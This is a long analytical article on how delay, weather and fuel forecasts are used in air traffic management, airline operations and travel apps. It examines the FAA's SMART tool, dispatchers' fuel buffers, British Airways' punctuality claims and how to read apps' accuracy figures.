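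These assurances address the fear that software will direct aircraft, but they don't include how often the forecasts are right, which a local manager needs to know to judge them. Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman who had called for the FAA to suspend SMART on the day it launched, seems to have drawn a similar distinction. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries, but Beyer still signed the request for a pause and called for independently verified testing.

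Other critics think SMART will not solve the larger problems of air traffic control, as Rose (2026) reported in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. One such problem is the shortage of controllers. If a sector can take fewer flights because too few controllers are available, a forecast can help managers spread the delay more sensibly but cannot restore the lost capacity.

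The FAA's announcement on 10 November did not answer the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November, saying they had received no substantive proof of validation. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against FAA employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout, and asked for a reply by 30 November.

On 13 November, three days after SMART's national launch, the FAA stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, reports that the timing drew suspicion to SMART, but that the agency attributed the failure to ageing communications equipment. The disruption will still make SMART harder to evaluate, because it added to November's delays for reasons unrelated to the system.

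### Fog at San Francisco

Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, told the Associated Press that no other country has a working AI tool like SMART. But traffic managers have used narrower forecasts for much longer. San Francisco's forecasts of when low cloud will clear illustrate how hard it is to act on a probability.

San Francisco's parallel runways are only 750 feet apart. In clear weather, pilots can see each other and land side by side, so the airport can take about 60 arrivals an hour. On many summer mornings, low cloud from the Pacific cuts the rate to about 30, and the FAA starts a ground delay program. The cloud usually clears before midday, but air traffic managers have to release the longer flights hours before they can see whether it has.

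Researchers funded by the FAA built a system that forecasts when stratus cloud will clear and the probability that it will be gone by certain hours. Managers still had to decide how high that probability should be before they released flights. In *A Model for Determining Ground Delay Program Parameters Using a Probabilistic Forecast of Stratus Clearing*, Cook and Wood (2010) proposed using the forecast to choose the ground delay program, weighing unnecessary waiting on the ground against the risk of too many aircraft arriving under cloud.

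In the earlier ground-holding example, waiting cost 1 unit on the ground and 3 in the air, so a manager should release flights once the chance of clearing exceeds two thirds. If waiting in the air costs $r$ times as much as on the ground, the threshold is $1-1/r$.

A single release threshold does not suit all flights, because the airspace around an airport has room for only a limited number of circling aircraft. Suppose 30 flights are waiting, and holding each one counts as 1 unit. If flights are released and the cloud persists, ten can circle, at 3 units each, and any others must divert, at 15 units each. The first ten are then worth releasing if the chance of clearing is above 67%, but the other twenty only if it is above 93%. At 80%, the best plan is to release ten flights and hold twenty. A manager who treats 80% as certain will release too many, while waiting for near certainty wastes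 ten landing slots on most such mornings.

### What managers' decisions reveal

If managers' past decisions are reasonable, an analyst can use them to infer the costs the managers had in mind. A manager who releases flights at a 90% chance of clearing but not at 80% is acting as if a minute in the air costs five to ten times as much as a minute on the ground. This ratio is well above the range of 1.2 to 3 that Wu and colleagues cite.

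Such a manager may be right about the costs, since diversions and crowded airspace are expensive. But the manager could also be acting out of distrust of the forecast. If the manager believes that a stated 90% really means 70%, releasing at that point fits a cost ratio as low as 3.3. An analyst cannot tell these explanations apart from the decisions alone, and would also need to know what the manager believed, or at least whether the forecasts had been calibrated.

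In *Ground Delay Program Analytics with Behavioral Cloning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bloem and Bambos (2015) tried this kind of inference on real decisions. They used records of the weather, forecasts, traffic and ground delay programs at San Francisco and Newark to build two types of model that predict whether a program would be running in each hour. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that managers are minimising a weighted combination of costs, and searches for the weights that best explain their choices. Behavioural cloning learns which conditions go with which decisions, without modelling the costs.

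The cloning models, which were random forests, predicted the decisions substantially better than the models that inferred managers' costs. The inferred costs therefore call for caution, because managers may not have been minimising anything as simple as the assumed formula. Both types of model struggled to predict when a program would start or be cancelled. These decisions matter most, since a model can get most hours right by predicting that the current state will continue.

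Both types of evidence also suggested that managers responded mainly to current conditions and those expected in the next couple of hours. If so, a better forecast for six hours ahead would change little until managers became willing to use it. Their caution may be sensible given the forecasts they had, but it means that testing a new tool's accuracy does not show how much it will save.

### Reroutes in Texas

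NASA tested a more limited form of rerouting with airlines at the two main Dallas airports. Departing flights there leave the area through a few fixed points in the sky, and a storm near one of them creates a queue on the ground. NASA's software predicted each flight's wait and looked for another route that would get it to its destination sooner. The airline could then request the new route and air traffic control could approve it.

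Suppose a flight faces a 25-minute wait for its planned route. Another route has a 5-minute wait but takes 6 minutes longer to fly, so the flight would arrive 14 minutes earlier. Whether the reroute saves fuel depends on where the flight would have waited. An airliner burns about 4 gallons a minute while taxiing, so cutting 20 minutes from a queue on the taxiway saves about 80 gallons, roughly the extra fuel the longer route burns. If the aircraft would have waited at the gate with its engines off, the reroute burns nearly 80 gallons more.

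The airline is well placed to make this choice, because it knows which passengers have connections and how much fuel is on board. The traffic manager has a better idea of whether the other route is about to fill up. NASA's procedure required both to agree. SMART's recommendations start with the FAA instead, although the agency says its shared view of the traffic should help airlines and managers agree on routes and times.

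### Take-off times at Maastricht

EUROCONTROL's control centre at Maastricht manages high-altitude traffic over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany. It uses machine-learned predictions of take-off times. A flight that leaves 20 minutes late reaches Maastricht's airspace about 20 minutes late, perhaps in a different hour from the one managers had planned for.

Suppose an airspace sector can handle 40 flights an hour. Flight plans put 44 flights in it between 10:00 and 11:00 and 20 in the hour before, so a simple count predicts an overload of four. But if each flight has a 20% chance of slipping into the next hour, the expected number between 10:00 and 11:00 is 39.2, made up of 35.2 of the 44 flights planned for that hour and 4 of the 20 planned for the hour before. If the delays are independent, the chance of more than 40 flights is about 34%.

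A manager who relies on the count would restrict traffic, while one who uses the probability would do so only if the break-even probability were below 34%. Better take-off predictions show which flights are likely to take off late, which moves the probability closer to 0% or 100%. The calculation is less reliable on bad days, because a storm at one large airport can delay many of the flights together. Very high and very low counts are then both more likely than they would be if the delays were independent.

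This use also suits machine learning because managers already look at predicted traffic counts. More accurate take-off forecasts improve those counts without giving managers a new recommendation to accept or refuse. The forecasts are also fairly easy to check because every flight's actual take-off time is known within hours, although a traffic restriction can change the take-off time being predicted.

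### What regulators ask of advisory tools

A 2024 concept paper from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, gives guidance for machine learning and classifies applications by how much they leave to the human. Level 1 tools assist a person who makes the decision, either by helping them understand the situation (1A) or by helping them choose an action (1B). A tool that predicts take-off times would be 1A, and one that recommends reroutes would be 1B. At higher levels, the system makes some decisions or takes some actions itself.

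Even an assistant has to meet several requirements. The developer should define the conditions the tool is meant for, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test the model on separate data. Users should receive explanations that help them make their decisions, and someone should monitor the tool's performance once it is in service. For traffic forecasts, the hardest requirement is probably showing that the training data are representative, because the worst storms are rare.

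The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates models that stop learning before they enter service from models that continue to learn in use, and proposes addressing the first kind first. A model that has stopped learning gives the same answer to the same inputs, so tests done before launch still apply to it, but its calibration can drift as traffic changes. The roadmap also assigns responsibility to people and organisations, not to the AI.

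A more specific US rule, the 2025 White House memorandum M-25-21, covers federal agencies' own use of AI. It lists traffic control systems among the uses it presumes to be "high-impact". Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their effects with an independent review, and train the operators. An agency that decides a listed system is not high-impact, or waives a requirement, must record that in writing. The House Democrats asked the FAA which of these steps it had taken for SMART.

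Whether the memorandum covers SMART may depend on what "advisory" means in practice. The memorandum applies to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. The FAA could argue that SMART is only one input among many, since a local manager can refuse any recommendation. That argument would be stronger if managers often did refuse. If they accept nearly every recommendation, the forecast in effect determines the decision and needs the testing required for that role.

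## Forecasts in airline operations

An airline dispatcher can ignore a software recommendation as easily as an air traffic manager can. For fuel loading decisions, airlines record both the amount the software recommended and the amount the dispatcher chose.

### What dispatchers load

Megan Ryerson, Mark Hansen and colleagues studied these records for about 570,000 domestic flights by a large US airline in 2012–13. They published the results as *Landing on empty* (2015) and summarised them in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Should Maximum Contingency Fuel be Regulated for U.S. Civil Aviation?*

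US rules require enough fuel to reach the destination, continue to an alternate airport if the weather forecast is poor, and then fly for another 45 minutes. Dispatchers can add contingency fuel. The airline's software suggests amounts based on the difference between planned and actual fuel use on similar flights over the past year. Its "99% value" should let 99 flights in 100 land without using the 45-minute reserve.

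On three quarters of flights, dispatchers loaded at least 13 minutes more contingency fuel than the 99% value. On a typical flight, 4.48% of the fuel burned went to carrying fuel that the flight did not use, which cost the airline $223 million a year. No forecast could save all of that, since it would have to predict every flight's fuel burn exactly. Carrying contingency fuel above the 99% value and fuel for alternates that the rules did not require was more avoidable. It accounted for 1.04% of the fuel burned, or $51.7 million a year, which was about $72 for each of the airline's roughly 720,000 annual flights.

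Hao, Hansen and Ryerson (2016), in *Fueling for contingencies*, found that dispatchers respond to uncertainty by adding about one minute of fuel for each extra minute in the standard deviation of flying time. Some of the excess also comes from buffers and rounding up, which Munro and Mogford (2018), in a NASA study of how dispatchers plan fuel, list among their ways of coping with changes. If a dispatcher rounds up by 3 minutes, allows 4 for a late change in load and adds 5 at the captain's request, the flight carries 12 extra minutes of fuel, even though nobody decided on that total.

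### Blame and the cost of a diversion

Whether the $72 is wasted depends on how many diversions the extra fuel prevents. Ryerson and colleagues estimate that a diversion costs about $25,000. The $6,000 used earlier covers only an extra hour of flying and taxiing. At $25,000, the extra fuel pays for itself if it prevents a diversion on one flight in 350. If the 99% value is accurate, one flight in 100 would use up the extra fuel, so it is worth carrying if at least 29% of those flights would divert without it.

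The true share is probably much lower, because those flights would still have their 45-minute reserve. But dispatchers at this airline said a flight should use that reserve only in extraordinary circumstances. Ryerson and colleagues suggest the FAA could explain how airlines may use part of it.

In *Changing Fuel Loading Behavior to Improve Airline Fuel Efficiency*, Kang (2017) estimated how 96 dispatchers at one airline weighed the risk of loading too little fuel against the risk of loading too much. Kang worked backwards from the fuel they loaded, using the formula that normally gives the best quantile for a given weighting of the two risks. On average, the dispatchers acted as if loading a minute too little fuel was about 1,200 times as bad as loading a minute too much.

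Carrying an unneeded minute of fuel costs about $2 on a two-hour flight. The dispatchers' choices imply that a missing minute costs about 1,200 times as much, or $2,400, so a ten-minute shortfall would cost about as much as a diversion. Those choices would suit the airline if nearly every ten-minute shortfall caused a diversion. If only one in ten did, the ratio should be closer to 120.

The 1,200 figure is also rough, because it depends on the far tail of an assumed normal distribution. Suppose a dispatcher always adds 30 minutes and flights burn the planned amount on average. The formula then gives a ratio of about 2,300 if the standard deviation is 9 minutes, but only 740 if it is 10 minutes.

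One likely reason for the large fuel buffers is that dispatchers weigh diversions and fuel differently from airlines. A dispatcher may have to explain a diversion to a manager, but nobody is likely to ask about $20 spent on carrying ten unneeded minutes of fuel. If a diversion costs $25,000, carrying those ten minutes saves the airline money on average only when the chance that they prevent a diversion is above 0.08%. A dispatcher who gives the diversion twice as much weight as the airline does, and the fuel cost half as much, will add the fuel whenever that chance is above 0.02%, including on flights where the airline would rather save the money.

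Distrust of the forecasts could also explain these decisions, as it could those of San Francisco's traffic managers. There is good reason for distrust, because the software groups past flights by route and hour but does not account for the type of aircraft or the day's weather. Kang found that covering 99% of flights required 16 minutes of extra fuel on an Airbus A319 and almost 30 on a Boeing 757-200. A single value for both would be too low for the Boeing, and a dispatcher who knew this would be right to add more.

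Kang also surveyed the dispatchers and found that those who were more attentive to detail loaded less extra fuel. Kang suggests that airlines look for this trait when hiring, but the benefit would be small. A dispatcher one standard deviation more attentive had a cost ratio about 24% lower, which reduces the best buffer by less than a minute. Airlines might achieve more by reviewing a dispatcher's fuel loads over hundreds of flights instead of investigating single diversions.

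### Thresholds fixed in advance

A fixed rule can relieve the dispatcher of some of the blame. If the dispatcher followed the rule and the flight still diverted, the airline can examine the rule instead.

Airport weather forecasts use fixed probability thresholds. A forecaster who sees a 30% or 40% chance of fog can add it to the main forecast with the marker PROB30 or PROB40. Under international standards, forecasters should leave out anything less likely than 30% and include anything at 50% or above without stating a probability.

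Probability markers in airport weather forecasts, such as PROB30, affect how much fuel a flight must carry. In the United States, a flight needs an alternate airport if the forecast shows cloud below 2,000 feet or visibility below three miles within an hour of its arrival. The FAA counts the worst conditions in the forecast, including those marked PROB30. Low cloud therefore triggers the requirement once its forecast probability reaches 30%, and a higher probability makes no difference. European guidance also considers how long the weather will last, so a planner may disregard a PROB40 shower but not PROB40 fog.

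A 30% threshold is far too high for fuel decisions. If a diversion costs $25,000, the break-even probability for carrying 30 extra minutes of fuel on a two-hour flight falls from the 1% calculated earlier to 0.24%. With a 20% chance of fog that would force a diversion without the extra fuel, the expected loss would be more than eighty times the cost of carrying that fuel, yet the forecast would not mention the fog. A dispatcher who sees no fog in a forecast knows only that the forecaster thought it less than 30% likely, which is another sensible reason to add fuel.

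US forecasters use only PROB30, and not for the first nine hours of a forecast. They issue a new forecast every six hours, and dispatchers plan domestic flights about two hours before departure, so most short flights land within those nine hours. The dispatchers of those flights therefore get no probability. Keith and Leyton's experiment, described earlier, suggests that leaving out probabilities can be expensive.

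An airline can set its own, more suitable thresholds. *Contingency Fuel Prediction with Explainable Machine Learning for Airline Operations* (Lothaller, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Delft University of Technology and KLM, describes a statistical model that a major European airline has used since 1986. The model aims to cover the fuel needs of a certain percentage of flights, such as 90% or 99%, depending on the forecast weather, available runways and expected congestion.

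Under the best-quantile formula, a 90% target implies that a missing minute of fuel is nine times as bad as an unneeded one, and a 99% target implies that it is 99 times as bad. Both ratios are far below the US dispatchers' ratio of 1,200. The airline's model set more fuel than its labels suggest, since the amount for 90% coverage was enough on 96.7% of the test flights.

### What a better fuel forecast could save

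Kang combined several machine-learning models to predict how much fuel each flight by a US airline would burn. The combined model's mean squared error was half that of the airline's own software. Kang then proposed loading enough contingency fuel to cover the upper end of a 95% prediction range.

The range covered about the right share of flights, but using it to set fuel loads was less safe than current practice. Between 1.7% and 2.0% of test flights would have used some of their reserve, compared with at most 0.03% when dispatchers chose the fuel. Kang therefore increased the recommended amounts by up to 20% to match the dispatchers' safety record. The estimated saving was still $61.5 million a year, or about $97 per flight.

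Among some 73,700 test flights, about 16 used reserve fuel under the dispatchers' choices and about 12 would have done so under the adjusted rule. These are too few cases to show that the two are equally safe. The random split between training and test flights also made the test easier.

A related method improves the airline's existing percentages instead of its fuel predictions. *Quantile Regression–Based Estimation of Dynamic Statistical Contingency Fuel* (Kang and Hansen, 2021) estimates that this method would save $19 million to $65 million a year. Only the $19 million saving would leave the risk of using reserve fuel unchanged.

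The European study found a much smaller saving. Lothaller and colleagues trained their model on flights from 2023 and 2024 and tested it on 74,598 flights from the first four months of 2025. The model cut the cost of carrying excess contingency fuel by 11%, or about $162,000 ($2.17 per flight), and slightly fewer flights used the fuel for their alternate airport. The airline could instead have had 22% fewer such flights without changing its costs. Lothaller and colleagues acknowledge that the fuel savings are not large.

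The gap between $97 and $2.17 comes mainly from the studies' different baselines, and fuel prices explain little of it. Kang compared the model with the fuel dispatchers actually loaded, while Lothaller and colleagues compared theirs with a statistical rule that already worked well. Most of the potential saving in the US study therefore probably comes from persuading dispatchers to load less, and only a small part from predicting fuel needs more accurately.

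Kang's estimate assumes that dispatchers would follow the new recommendations, although they routinely exceeded the old ones. Lothaller and colleagues hope to win dispatchers' trust by explaining their model's recommendations. For one flight, the model recommended 8.3 minutes of fuel instead of its usual 5.6, and a chart showed that strong gusts had added 1.4 minutes. They did not test whether such charts lead dispatchers or pilots to load less fuel.

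### Holding, delaying and rerouting

Airlines also use forecasts to recommend actions on the day of the flight. No independent or controlled evaluations of the three US tools described here seem to have been published, so the evidence for them comes mainly from the companies.

**United's ConnectionSaver** identifies departing flights that could wait for late connecting passengers. It estimates when those passengers will reach the gate and whether the flight can wait for them and still arrive on time. When it introduced the tool in 2019, United reported that during a four-month trial at Denver and Chicago O'Hare, more than 14,000 passengers had made connections they would otherwise have missed. The average hold was six minutes.

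At the costs used earlier, holding a flight with 150 passengers for six minutes costs up to $408 in operating costs and $705 in passengers' time. If a missed connection means a four-hour wait, the hold is worthwhile only if it saves at least six passengers from missing their connection. But if the flight can make up the six minutes without burning more fuel, those on board arrive no later, and saving three passengers' connections is enough. The forecast of the held flight's arrival therefore matters as much as the forecast of when the late passengers will reach the gate.

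United's count includes everyone who caught a held flight, so it doesn't measure how many more passengers made their connections because of the tool. Some might have reached the gate in time anyway, and staff held flights before the software existed. To measure the difference, United could choose at random whether to hold flights that the tool rates as borderline, then compare how late all the affected passengers reach their final destinations.

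American's Hub Efficiency Analytics Tool helps the airline decide, before a storm reaches a hub, whether to delay arriving flights early to avoid cancelling them later. Suppose that delaying 50 flights costs $2,000 each, or $100,000. If the airline waits and the storm arrives, it has to cancel 20 flights at $15,000 each, or $300,000. Delaying early is worthwhile if the chance of the storm is above one third. If the storm would still force five cancellations despite the early delays, the chance has to be above 44%.

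American credits the tool with preventing cancellations. Any count of prevented cancellations depends on an estimate of how many flights the airline would have cancelled without the tool, and storms differ too much for a comparison with last year's to be reliable. The count also leaves out the delays caused by false alarms, for example when the airline delays 50 flights for a storm that misses the hub. A fairer measure would be the total passenger delay on every day when the tool recommended action, whether or not the storm came.

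**Flyways**, from the company that makes SMART, suggests new routes to dispatchers. Alaska Airlines reported saving 480,000 gallons of fuel in a six-month trial of the system. As with SMART's reroutes, the real saving depends on how the flights would have flown without it.

The original route might have taken less time than planned, because controllers often give pilots shortcuts. If the plan was for 180 minutes and the suggested route took 174, the apparent saving is six minutes. If controllers would have cut four minutes from the original route anyway, the real saving is two. To measure the real saving, Alaska, like the FAA, would have to withhold a random share of suggestions. Comparing accepted suggestions with refused ones would not be enough, because dispatchers may refuse those they expect to fail.

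### British Airways at Heathrow

British Airways (2025) made the boldest claim, reporting in a press release that 86% of its flights from Heathrow left on time in the first quarter of 2025, its best performance on record, compared with 46% in 2008. Its chief executive, Sean Doyle, called the technology a "real gamechanger". PYMNTS's *AI Helped British Airways Reach Its Best On-Time Performance* (2026) repeated the 86% figure more than a year later.

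The comparison with 2008 exaggerates the improvement because the airline made its chaotic move to Terminal 5 that year. In other comparisons, the improvement looks much smaller or seems to have other causes.

| Comparison | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British Airways departures, 2008 and early 2025 | 46% | 86% | +40 |
| British Airways departures, early 2024 and early 2025 | 79.1% | 86% | +7 |
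| British Airways' record month, April 2017 and February 2025 | 89% | 90% | +1 |
| British Airways arrivals, December 2024 and February 2025 | 70.1% | 86.9% | +17 |
| Virgin Atlantic arrivals, 2024 and 2025 | 74.0% | 83.5% | +9 |

The 2024 and 2017 figures come from Head for Points' *British Airways turns a corner with record punctuality in February 2025* (2025). The 79.1% may cover all of the airline's airports, not just Heathrow. The April 2017 record suggests that the airline could come close to its best month without the current investment programme.

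Punctuality can also change quickly for other reasons. Breaking Travel News' *Cirium’s Global On-Time Performance Report* (2025) reports a 17-point rise in on-time arrivals between December and February. The tools are unlikely to have improved that much in two months. Head for Points, citing the aviation analytics company Cirium, adds that the airline's figure was lower in January 2025 than in January 2024.

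Other airlines improved too. Cirium named Virgin Atlantic, which also flies mainly from Heathrow, the most improved large airline of 2025. STV News' *Tui among worst airlines for UK flight delays, new analysis shows* (2026) reports that the average delay across the airlines in its analysis fell from 18 minutes 18 seconds in 2024 to 14 minutes 48 seconds in 2025. British Airways had more room to improve than Virgin Atlantic, since Travel Weekly reports that only 67.8% of its flights arrived on time in 2024.

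Part of the gain may come from how British Airways counts on-time departures. Head for Points cites reports from frequent flyers that the airline now records a departure when the crew releases the parking brake. If the crew does this two minutes before the aircraft moves, a flight that moves 16 minutes late now counts as on time. The airline also bases its figures on 89 "operational days", although the quarter had 90. Heathrow was closed for most of 21 March after a fire at an electrical substation, which probably explains the missing day.

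The new software was one of many changes. The airline spent £100 million to make its operation more resilient, created 600 jobs at Heathrow, moved its data centres to the cloud and introduced about 830 projects in all. The Irish Times (2025), carrying a Financial Times report, notes that the first quarter is usually the quietest for airlines. The Financial Times also analysed the UK regulator's data for the year to February 2025 and found that British Airways flights from Heathrow were less likely than rivals' to face severe disruption, but that delays of more than an hour were still more common than before the pandemic.

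British Airways says that one tool, which chooses a parking stand for each arriving aircraft based on its passengers' onward connections, has saved 160,000 minutes of delay. It says that another, which reroutes flights around bad weather, has prevented a further 243,000 minutes. The airline does not give the period or explain how it calculated the savings. If the two totals cover 250,000 flights, the combined saving averages 1.6 minutes per flight, which is useful but could not explain most of a large rise in punctuality.

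A third tool recommends cancellations, delays or aircraft swaps when something disrupts the schedule. British Airways has used it to model 163 scenarios, but that number doesn't measure how often staff followed its advice or whether the results were better. Cancelling one flight can free an aircraft or crew for another, so the cancellations it recommends could raise the on-time percentage if the airline counts only flights that leave.

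The tool closest to the delay forecasts described so far predicts which routes are likely to face delays, so that staff can take extra measures. British Airways reports no saving for it.

The stand tool would be the easiest to test, because the airline allocates stands many times a day. The airline could use the tool on randomly chosen days and its previous method on the others, then compare how many passengers miss their connections. New staff and better weather would affect both groups of days about equally, so after a few months the difference would mostly be due to the tool.

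## Forecasts for travellers

Airlines share few of their delay forecasts with passengers. Travellers can instead look up a flight's past punctuality when they book, check its status in a search engine and get alerts from an app on the day. These services have improved a great deal since 2009, but travellers can learn little from the published accuracy figures about how far to rely on them.

### From punctuality codes to phone alerts

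The one-digit punctuality code that US travellers can see at booking, described earlier, covers only one past month. If a daily flight is on time 80% of the time in the long run, its figure for a single month could easily be anywhere from 66% to 94% by chance alone, so its code could be 6, 7, 8 or 9. The month covered may also be in a calmer season than the trip.

FlightCaster, a San Francisco service, combined ten years of flight records with official weather forecasts to predict delays up to six hours before departure, according to The Expeditioner's *The Latest in Flight Delay Prediction Technology* (2009). It gave each flight three probabilities, for being on time, up to an hour late and more than an hour late. *Flight Delay Prediction* (Martinez, 2012) reports that it used the same estimates for every flight when it had no recent information.

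Martinez wrote this master's thesis with Amadeus, a company that processes travel bookings, and wanted to help people who book months ahead. If a traveller has 25 minutes to spare at a connection, the useful figure is the chance that the first flight arrives more than 25 minutes late. Martinez estimated such chances from past US flights, giving more weight to those most like the flight in question. In simplified form, the chance of a delay longer than $t$ is

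$$P(\text{delay}>t) \approx \frac{\text{total weight of past flights more than } t \text{ late}}{\text{total weight of all past flights}}.$$

Suppose 100 past flights arrived at the same hour, and 25 of them were more than 25 minutes late. Another 200 arrived an hour earlier or later, and 30 of those were that late. If each flight in the second group counts half as much, the estimated chance of such a delay is (25 + 15)/(100 + 100), or 20%. Including the neighbouring hours makes the estimate less vulnerable to chance, but it can mislead if delays change quickly from hour to hour.

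Google added delay predictions to its flight search in January 2018. In *Get help with cheaper flights and potential flight delays this winter*, Google promised to flag a delay only when it was at least 80% confident. Vanian (2018) reported in *Google Flights Will Now Tell You About Flight Delays* that Google disclosed little about its method except that it applied machine learning to past flight data. By December, Google gave the threshold as 85% and was starting to send alerts to phones.

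Flighty, an app for Apple devices launched in 2019, follows the inbound aircraft from 25 hours before departure and shows its own predicted time beside the airline's. Its rivals include Aviate and byAir. Smith (2026) recommends Aviate for Android phones in *6 Cool Aviate Features That Make It The Best Flighty Alternative*. byAir's *Flight Tracker & Status* describes predictions that start six hours before departure and use data on the inbound aircraft, weather, airport congestion and air traffic. *Flighty App Predicts When Airport's Delays Will End* (Volvoikar, 2026) describes a later Flighty feature that monitors conditions at over 14,000 airports.

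### What the accuracy claims mean

Springwise's *New tool for predicting flight delays* reported FlightCaster's claim to predict more than 95% of arrival delays. Flighty's *Help Center* describes its predictions as "over 95% accurate", and its App Store page, *Live Flight Tracker*, advertises alerts that arrive 2 to 90 minutes earlier than those from airline apps.

| Service | Claim | What a traveller would also need to know |
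| --- | --- | --- |
| FlightCaster, 2009 | Predicts over 95% of arrival delays | How many on-time flights it flagged |
| Google, 2018 | Flags a delay at 80% confidence, later 85% | How often flagged flights were late, and how many late flights it missed |
| Flighty, 2026 | Predictions over 95% accurate | What counts as accurate, and on which flights |
| Flighty, 2026 | Alerts 2 to 90 minutes faster | The typical lead, and over which airlines |

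FlightCaster's figure appears to be the share of late flights it caught. A service could reach 100% on that measure by flagging every flight.

Google's 80% figure is a threshold for showing a prediction, but it is easily mistaken for an accuracy rate. Reints (2018), in *Google Assistant Can Tell You If Your Flight Will Be Delayed*, wrote that Google could predict with 85% certainty whether a flight would be delayed, but the threshold applies only to the flights Google flags. If 200 of 1,000 flights are late and a service flags 50, of which 44 are late, its warnings are right 88% of the time, but it misses 156 late flights. A traveller who gets no warning still has about a 16% chance of a late flight, not much below the 20% average for all flights.

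Flighty's 95% accuracy figure could well be true without being impressive, because the company makes these predictions when the inbound aircraft is running late. If that aircraft is two hours late and the schedule has ten spare minutes on the ground, almost anyone could predict that the next flight will leave late. Predicting the departure time to within five minutes would be much harder. In Derie's test at Swiss, described earlier, a range containing 87% of turnaround times was about 45 minutes wide, so 95% accuracy to within a few minutes would be surprising.

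The app also lists crew and maintenance problems among the causes it does not cover. These are among the problems within the airline's control, which together accounted for 30% of late US flights in June 2026. The absence of a predicted delay is therefore not a forecast that the flight will be on time.

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of these services. Henderson (2026), in *Flighty app gets some upgrades*, praises the app from personal use and quotes a satisfied customer, but does not count how often its predictions were right. A tester could record each service's prediction and the airline's posted time six, three and one hours before departure for a few thousand flights, then compare their errors. The sample would have to include flights with no predicted delay.

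### Why airlines post short delays

An app's predicted departure time can be more accurate than the airline's posted time even if the airline's own forecast is at least as good, because the airline also considers how passengers will respond to the time it posts. If it posts a two-hour delay and engineers fix the aircraft in 40 minutes, passengers may be in a restaurant or still at home, and the airline has to wait for them or leave without them. It therefore has a reason to post the earliest time at which the flight might leave.

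A delay can also grow in steps even if the airline is honest. Suppose engineers have a 50% chance of fixing a fault in each half hour. The most likely delay is then 30 minutes, but the average is 60. Half the flights leave 30 minutes late. If the airline always posts the most likely time, passengers on one flight in eight see the posted delay grow at least three times.

Airlines also have commercial reasons not to post the full delay they expect straight away. A delay of three hours can entitle US domestic passengers to a refund if they decide not to travel, so an airline that expects a 190-minute delay may keep more customers by first posting 150 minutes. Flighty accuses airlines on its website of keeping delay information "under wraps until the last minute", but it has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells an alternative source of that information.

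Upward revisions alone do not prove this motive, since the engineers' honest estimates would also produce them. An unusually high number of posted delays just under three hours would be better evidence. To look for this pattern, researchers would need a history of the posted times, but most delay databases contain only the final outcome. *Is Your Flight Really on Time?* (Penn, Garrow and Newman, 2015) uses data from the flight-tracking company FlightStats to study when US airlines announce delays.

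British passengers want better information during disruption. The UK Civil Aviation Authority commissioned a study, *Airline Communication with Passengers During Disruption* (2025). The authority's consumer director, Selina Chadha, told Travel Radar that the research showed a clear gap between what passengers expect from airlines and what they get.

### Which flight to book

If two flights have the same fare and are equally convenient, even a weak forecast is worth using, because the traveller gives up nothing by choosing the one predicted to be more punctual. Choosing a longer connection adds travel time, so it takes a more reliable forecast to justify it.

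Suppose a traveller's first flight is the invented evening flight from earlier, whose delay has a 75% quantile of 19 minutes and a 95% quantile of 70 minutes. The traveller needs 35 minutes to change planes. A 54-minute connection leaves 19 minutes to spare, so the traveller misses it 25% of the time. A 105-minute connection leaves 70 minutes to spare, which lowers the risk to 5%.

The longer connection adds 51 minutes to the journey and cuts the risk of missing the onward flight by 20 percentage points. It is worth booking if a missed connection would delay the traveller by more than 51/0.20 = 255 minutes. The short connection is therefore slightly better if the next flight leaves four hours after the missed one, but the longer connection is clearly better if the next flight leaves the following morning.

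### When to leave for the airport

Leaving home later is the most tempting response to a predicted delay. If an app predicts that an 18:00 flight will leave at 19:00, a traveller who usually allows just enough time to reach the gate might stay home for another hour. That hour is worth at most $47, the FAA's value of an hour. If the flight then left on time, the traveller would miss it and lose $300 on a new ticket and $188 on a four-hour wait, a total of $488.

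If the prediction is right 90% of the time and the flight otherwise departs on time, leaving home an hour later gains the traveller $47 but adds an expected loss of $48.80, so it is not quite worthwhile. But the traveller can work or eat at the airport, which reduces the gain from leaving later. If an hour at home is worth only $23.50 more than an hour at the airport, the prediction has to be right more than 95% of the time for leaving later to be worthwhile.

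That calculation overstates the app's value, because a delay can get shorter without disappearing. If 60 minutes is the median of the forecast, the flight has a 50% chance of leaving less than an hour late. The next table uses an invented distribution with that median and values the time at home at the full $47 an hour.

| Leave home later by | Value of the time | Chance that the delay is shorter | Expected loss from missing the flight | Net result |
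| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | $12 | 2% | $10 | +$2 |
| 30 minutes | $24 | 5% | $24 | −$1 |
| 45 minutes | $35 | 20% | $98 | −$62 |
| 60 minutes | $47 | 50% | $244 | −$197 |

In this example, a forecast that the flight will be at least 15 minutes late is right 98% of the time, but a traveller who leaves home an hour later misses the flight half the time. To decide when to leave, the traveller needs a low quantile of the delay, such as the 2% or 5% quantile, rather than the median or the app's overall accuracy.

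Delays caused by a late inbound aircraft are especially likely to disappear, because the airline can assign another aircraft. Air traffic managers can also bring a take-off slot forward, and ground staff can work faster, as they did for one flight in the KLM trial. A traveller who is still at home when the delay shrinks may not be able to reach the airport in time. Check-in and bag-drop deadlines may stay the same even if the flight does leave late.

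Google still advised people to arrive with time to spare when it introduced its predictions. Flighty released its "When to Leave" feature on 11 November 2026. Kim's *Flighty app* (2026) reports that users enter times for up to nine airport procedures, such as parking and security, and the app adds them to the driving time. Euronews' *When should you leave for the airport?* (2026) reports that the app sends an alert 20 minutes before users need to leave.

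Adding up the typical time for each step of a journey leaves too little margin. If each of nine steps has a standard deviation of 5 minutes and they vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of 15 minutes. A traveller who allows only the average for each step will be late about half the time, and needs about 25 more minutes to be 95% sure of arriving on time. The margin may have to be larger because parking, check-in and security can all be slow on the same busy day.

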